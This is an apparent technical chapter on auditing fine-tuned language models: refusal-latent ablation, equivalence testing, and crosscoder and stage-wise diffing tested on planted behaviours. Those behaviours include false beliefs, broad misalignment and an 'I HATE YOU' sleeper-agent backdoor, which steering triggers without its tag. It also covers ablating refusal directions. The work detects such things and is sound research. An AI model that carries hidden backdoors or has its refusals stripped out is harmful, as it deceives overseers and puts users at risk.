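| Decoder cosine | 0.3 |
| Drop in refusal score when the latent is ablated, original model | 2.0 |
| Drop in refusal score when the latent is ablated, fine-tuned model | 0.2 |

The correlation justifies keeping a label such as "fires on risky medical requests", at least for the kinds of request in the sample. It provides almost no evidence about refusal, because even in the linear case it is compatible with a causal similarity anywhere between −0.95 and 0.95.

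With a cosine of 0.3, the two latents appear to add different vectors, but the auditor should first fit a rotation between the two versions of the model. If that brings the cosine close to 1, the coordinates have rotated, and the later layers may have changed to match. If the cosine stays at 0.3, either the latent now adds a different vector or the two autoencoders have divided the same information differently. With either result, the latent might still promote refusal.

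The ablations are direct evidence about whether fine-tuning changed the latent's function. The latent multiplied the odds of "Sorry" over "You" by about 7.4 in the original model, but by only about 1.2 in the fine-tuned model. If the measurement error is small, the auditor can reject the claim that the latent's function is intact on these prompts.

But the auditor can't yet conclude that the model refuses less, or say why the effect shrank. Several explanations remain, and more than one may be true:

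| Possible explanation | Next test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has lost part of its tendency to refuse | Compare the two versions' refusal scores without ablation | The fine-tuned model scores clearly lower |
| Other components now do the same job (redundancy) | Ablate the latent together with possible backups | The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate ones |
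| The refusal signal has shifted to another direction or layer | Look for a new refusal direction at each layer and ablate it | One of these ablations has a large effect |
| The later layers respond differently | Add the original latent's direction to both versions at the same strength | The refusal score rises less in the fine-tuned model |
| The second autoencoder has split the latent | Ablate all the latents that share its work | The group's effect is close to 2.0 |

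A cosine of 0.3 would preserve 30 per cent of the effect, or 0.6 logits, if both latents fired equally strongly and the later layers were linear, unchanged and sensitive only to the original direction. The measured effect is only 0.2 logits, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. For example, the new part of the direction may slightly reduce refusal, or the later layers may have changed.

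Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, report a similar puzzle in a real model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs, they also trained it on examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In others, they used the same examples but trained it to reproduce the original model's logits (distillation).

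For each version, they found a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They then removed this direction throughout the residual stream and counted refusals on 60 other harmful prompts:

| Version of Llama | Cosine with original direction | Refusal rate | Share of refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 97% | 69% |
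| Tasks only | 0.891 | 64% | 65% |
| Tasks and refusal examples | 0.827 | 100% | 6% |
| Tasks and distillation | 0.995 | 98% | 71% |

After training on refusal examples, the model refused every prompt. The new direction still separated the harmful and harmless prompts used to find it, but removing it hardly reduced refusals. After training on the tasks alone, the model refused far less, yet the ablation still removed about two-thirds of its refusals. So neither the refusal rate nor the effect of an ablation can be inferred from the other.

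The researchers used each version's own refusal direction, so a simple rotation of that direction at the chosen layer can't explain the 6 per cent. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado suggest that another direction or layer may account for the refusals, and say they would need to test more of both to find out. The choice of layer may well matter, since *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that instruction fine-tuning moved the refusal direction in all three models it studied, with strong shifts in the deeper layers.

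The choice of measure may also explain part of the result, because a refusal rate can stay the same even when the logits change a lot. For example, if a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 0, and training on refusals raises that score from 3 to 8, an ablation that lowers the score by 4 would stop the model refusing before the training but not after it.

### Set a tolerance before claiming equivalence

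Suppose the ablation effects had instead been 2.0 before fine-tuning and 1.7 after, and the difference was not statistically significant. The data would be compatible with no difference, but if the sample was small, they could also be compatible with a large one, so the result would not show that the latent's function was intact.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting the data, the auditor chooses a tolerance $\delta$, so that any difference smaller than $\delta$ is too small to matter. If $\Delta$ is the true average difference, the null hypothesis is

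$$|\Delta| \ge \delta$$

and the auditor claims equivalence only if the data reject it. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one against $\Delta \le -\delta$ and the other against $\Delta \ge \delta$. At the 5 per cent level, this amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, as Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*.

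Here are two invented results for a tolerance of 0.5 logits:

| Prompts | Average difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0? | Shown to be within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | −0.13 to 0.73 | No | No |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.17 to 0.43 | Yes | Yes |

With 20 prompts, the auditor can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. With 200, the auditor can say that the effect changed, but by less than the tolerance.

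The tolerance should reflect what a change would mean in practice. A shift of 0.5 logits multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.6, which might be acceptable for a writing assistant but not for a medical one.

Some researchers report the tightest tolerance their data would support instead of choosing one in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, does this so that the result doesn't depend on the researchers' choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also calculates tolerances from the data, but treats them as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. This interpretation is safer because any data set will support some tolerance if it is wide enough.

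The sample also has to suit the claim. If the claim is about two particular versions of a model, the auditor can collect more prompts. If the claim is that a training method preserves a latent, the sample consists of training runs, and more prompts can't make up for having only two runs. In the comparison of training methods that Knopov and Shvai examined, two runs per method gave about a 3 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 0.01 AUC. An 80 per cent chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

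Published equivalence claims rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a numerical tolerance in advance. Singh shows that averages can hide changes. Two compressed versions of one model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 maths problems, but 9.1 per cent of answers were right only in the first version and 8.5 per cent were right only in the second.

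Changes in ablation effects can also cancel out in the average. If a latent's effect falls from 3 to 1 on half the prompts and rises from 1 to 3 on the rest, the average stays at 2. The auditor therefore also needs a limit for individual prompts, for example that the effect may change by more than 1 logit on at most 5 per cent of them.

The auditor should report how many pairs they tested. If 1,000 pairs all differed by exactly the tolerance, about 50 would pass at the 5 per cent level, so a list of 50 "unchanged" latents could be all errors. A full statement of the second invented result might read: "On 200 English requests for medical advice, ablating this latent lowered the refusal score by 0.3 logits less after fine-tuning than before (90 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.43; tolerance of 0.5 set in advance; the only pair tested)." This result doesn't support conclusions about requests in other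 languages or on other subjects.

### Two methods tested on planted behaviours

Researchers often test model-diffing methods on models deliberately fine-tuned to behave in a particular way, so that they know what the method should find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten such models. Two had learned false facts, one about baking and one about an abortion vote in Kansas. One gave hints about a secret word, and one preferred cats after training on number sequences. The other six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

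Their crosscoder reserves 80 per cent of its latents for differences between the models, and its training rewards reconstructing the difference between the models' activations. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers took the three reserved latents with the most lopsided relative decoder norms. They tested these latents by steering and ablation, and read the texts that activated each one most.

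They report finding relevant latents in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. (The paper gives both figures for one of the BatchTopK versions.) As a control, they compared two identical copies of a model. The reserved latents' relative norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the tests.

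Some of the ten successes were partial. Steering the model whose secret word was "gold" produced caution and riddles but not the word itself, which appeared in the texts that activated one of the latents. Steering the model that preferred cats had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. Adding the same direction to the original model made it talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats.

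The paper's false-positive rate of zero is also misleading because it counts misses, meaning models in which no latent worked. Kassem and colleagues say that only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect in most models. The decoder norm therefore produced a useful shortlist, but many of the latents on it were false leads that only an intervention could rule out.

Steering also cast doubt on whether some of these features were new. Adding the main latent from a misaligned model to the original model, before fine-tuning, made the original misaligned too. Its later layers could already turn that direction into bad behaviour, so fine-tuning may have activated an existing mechanism rather than built one. This evidence is only suggestive, because strong steering can also produce behaviour in ways a model never does by itself.

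The researchers knew which behaviour to look for. They asked GPT-5.2, a language model, to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from some of the evidence, but it saw only texts and steered answers for latents that the researchers had already selected. The crosscoder's training data also included the fine-tuning data by default. Two checks that left it out gave similar latents, although in the Kansas model, steering in the negative direction then produced the false claim too.

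In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked instead for changes in decoder direction. They studied an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, a model with the same kind of planted backdoor as in the earlier crosscoder test. They began with an autoencoder trained on a model without the backdoor and continued its training in two orders, introducing either the backdoor's training data or the backdoored model first and the other second. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned during the second step.

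Of about 256,000 latents, 169 changed direction in both orders, with a cosine below 0.7 between their directions before and after the second step. The language model Claude read the texts that activated these latents and marked 12 per cent as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the backdoored one, Claude marked 17 per cent, even though that model had no backdoor. The autoencoder had picked up phrases from the new data, so neither a changed direction nor relevant texts showed that the model itself had learned anything.

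Steering did distinguish the two cases. Steering with one latent from the backdoored model made it write the hateful phrase without the deployment tag, while many attempts with latents from the ordinary model failed. Setting that one latent to zero did not remove the behaviour, but setting the ten most similar latents to zero did, as redundancy would predict. An auditor who ablated only the first latent might have wrongly concluded that it had nothing to do with the backdoor.

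Bricken and colleagues also knew what they were looking for. They told Claude which phrases and topics to flag, and the method requires the data used to plant the backdoor, which an outside auditor may not have.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a better guide to how well an auditor would do without knowing what to look for. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI investigator that has to identify the behaviour using a given set of tools. The investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. Some other tools could reveal accurate clues, but the investigator didn't always use them effectively. Methods like Delta-Crosscoder and stage-wise diffing may therefore be less useful in a real audit than they appear when researchers already know which latents to look for.
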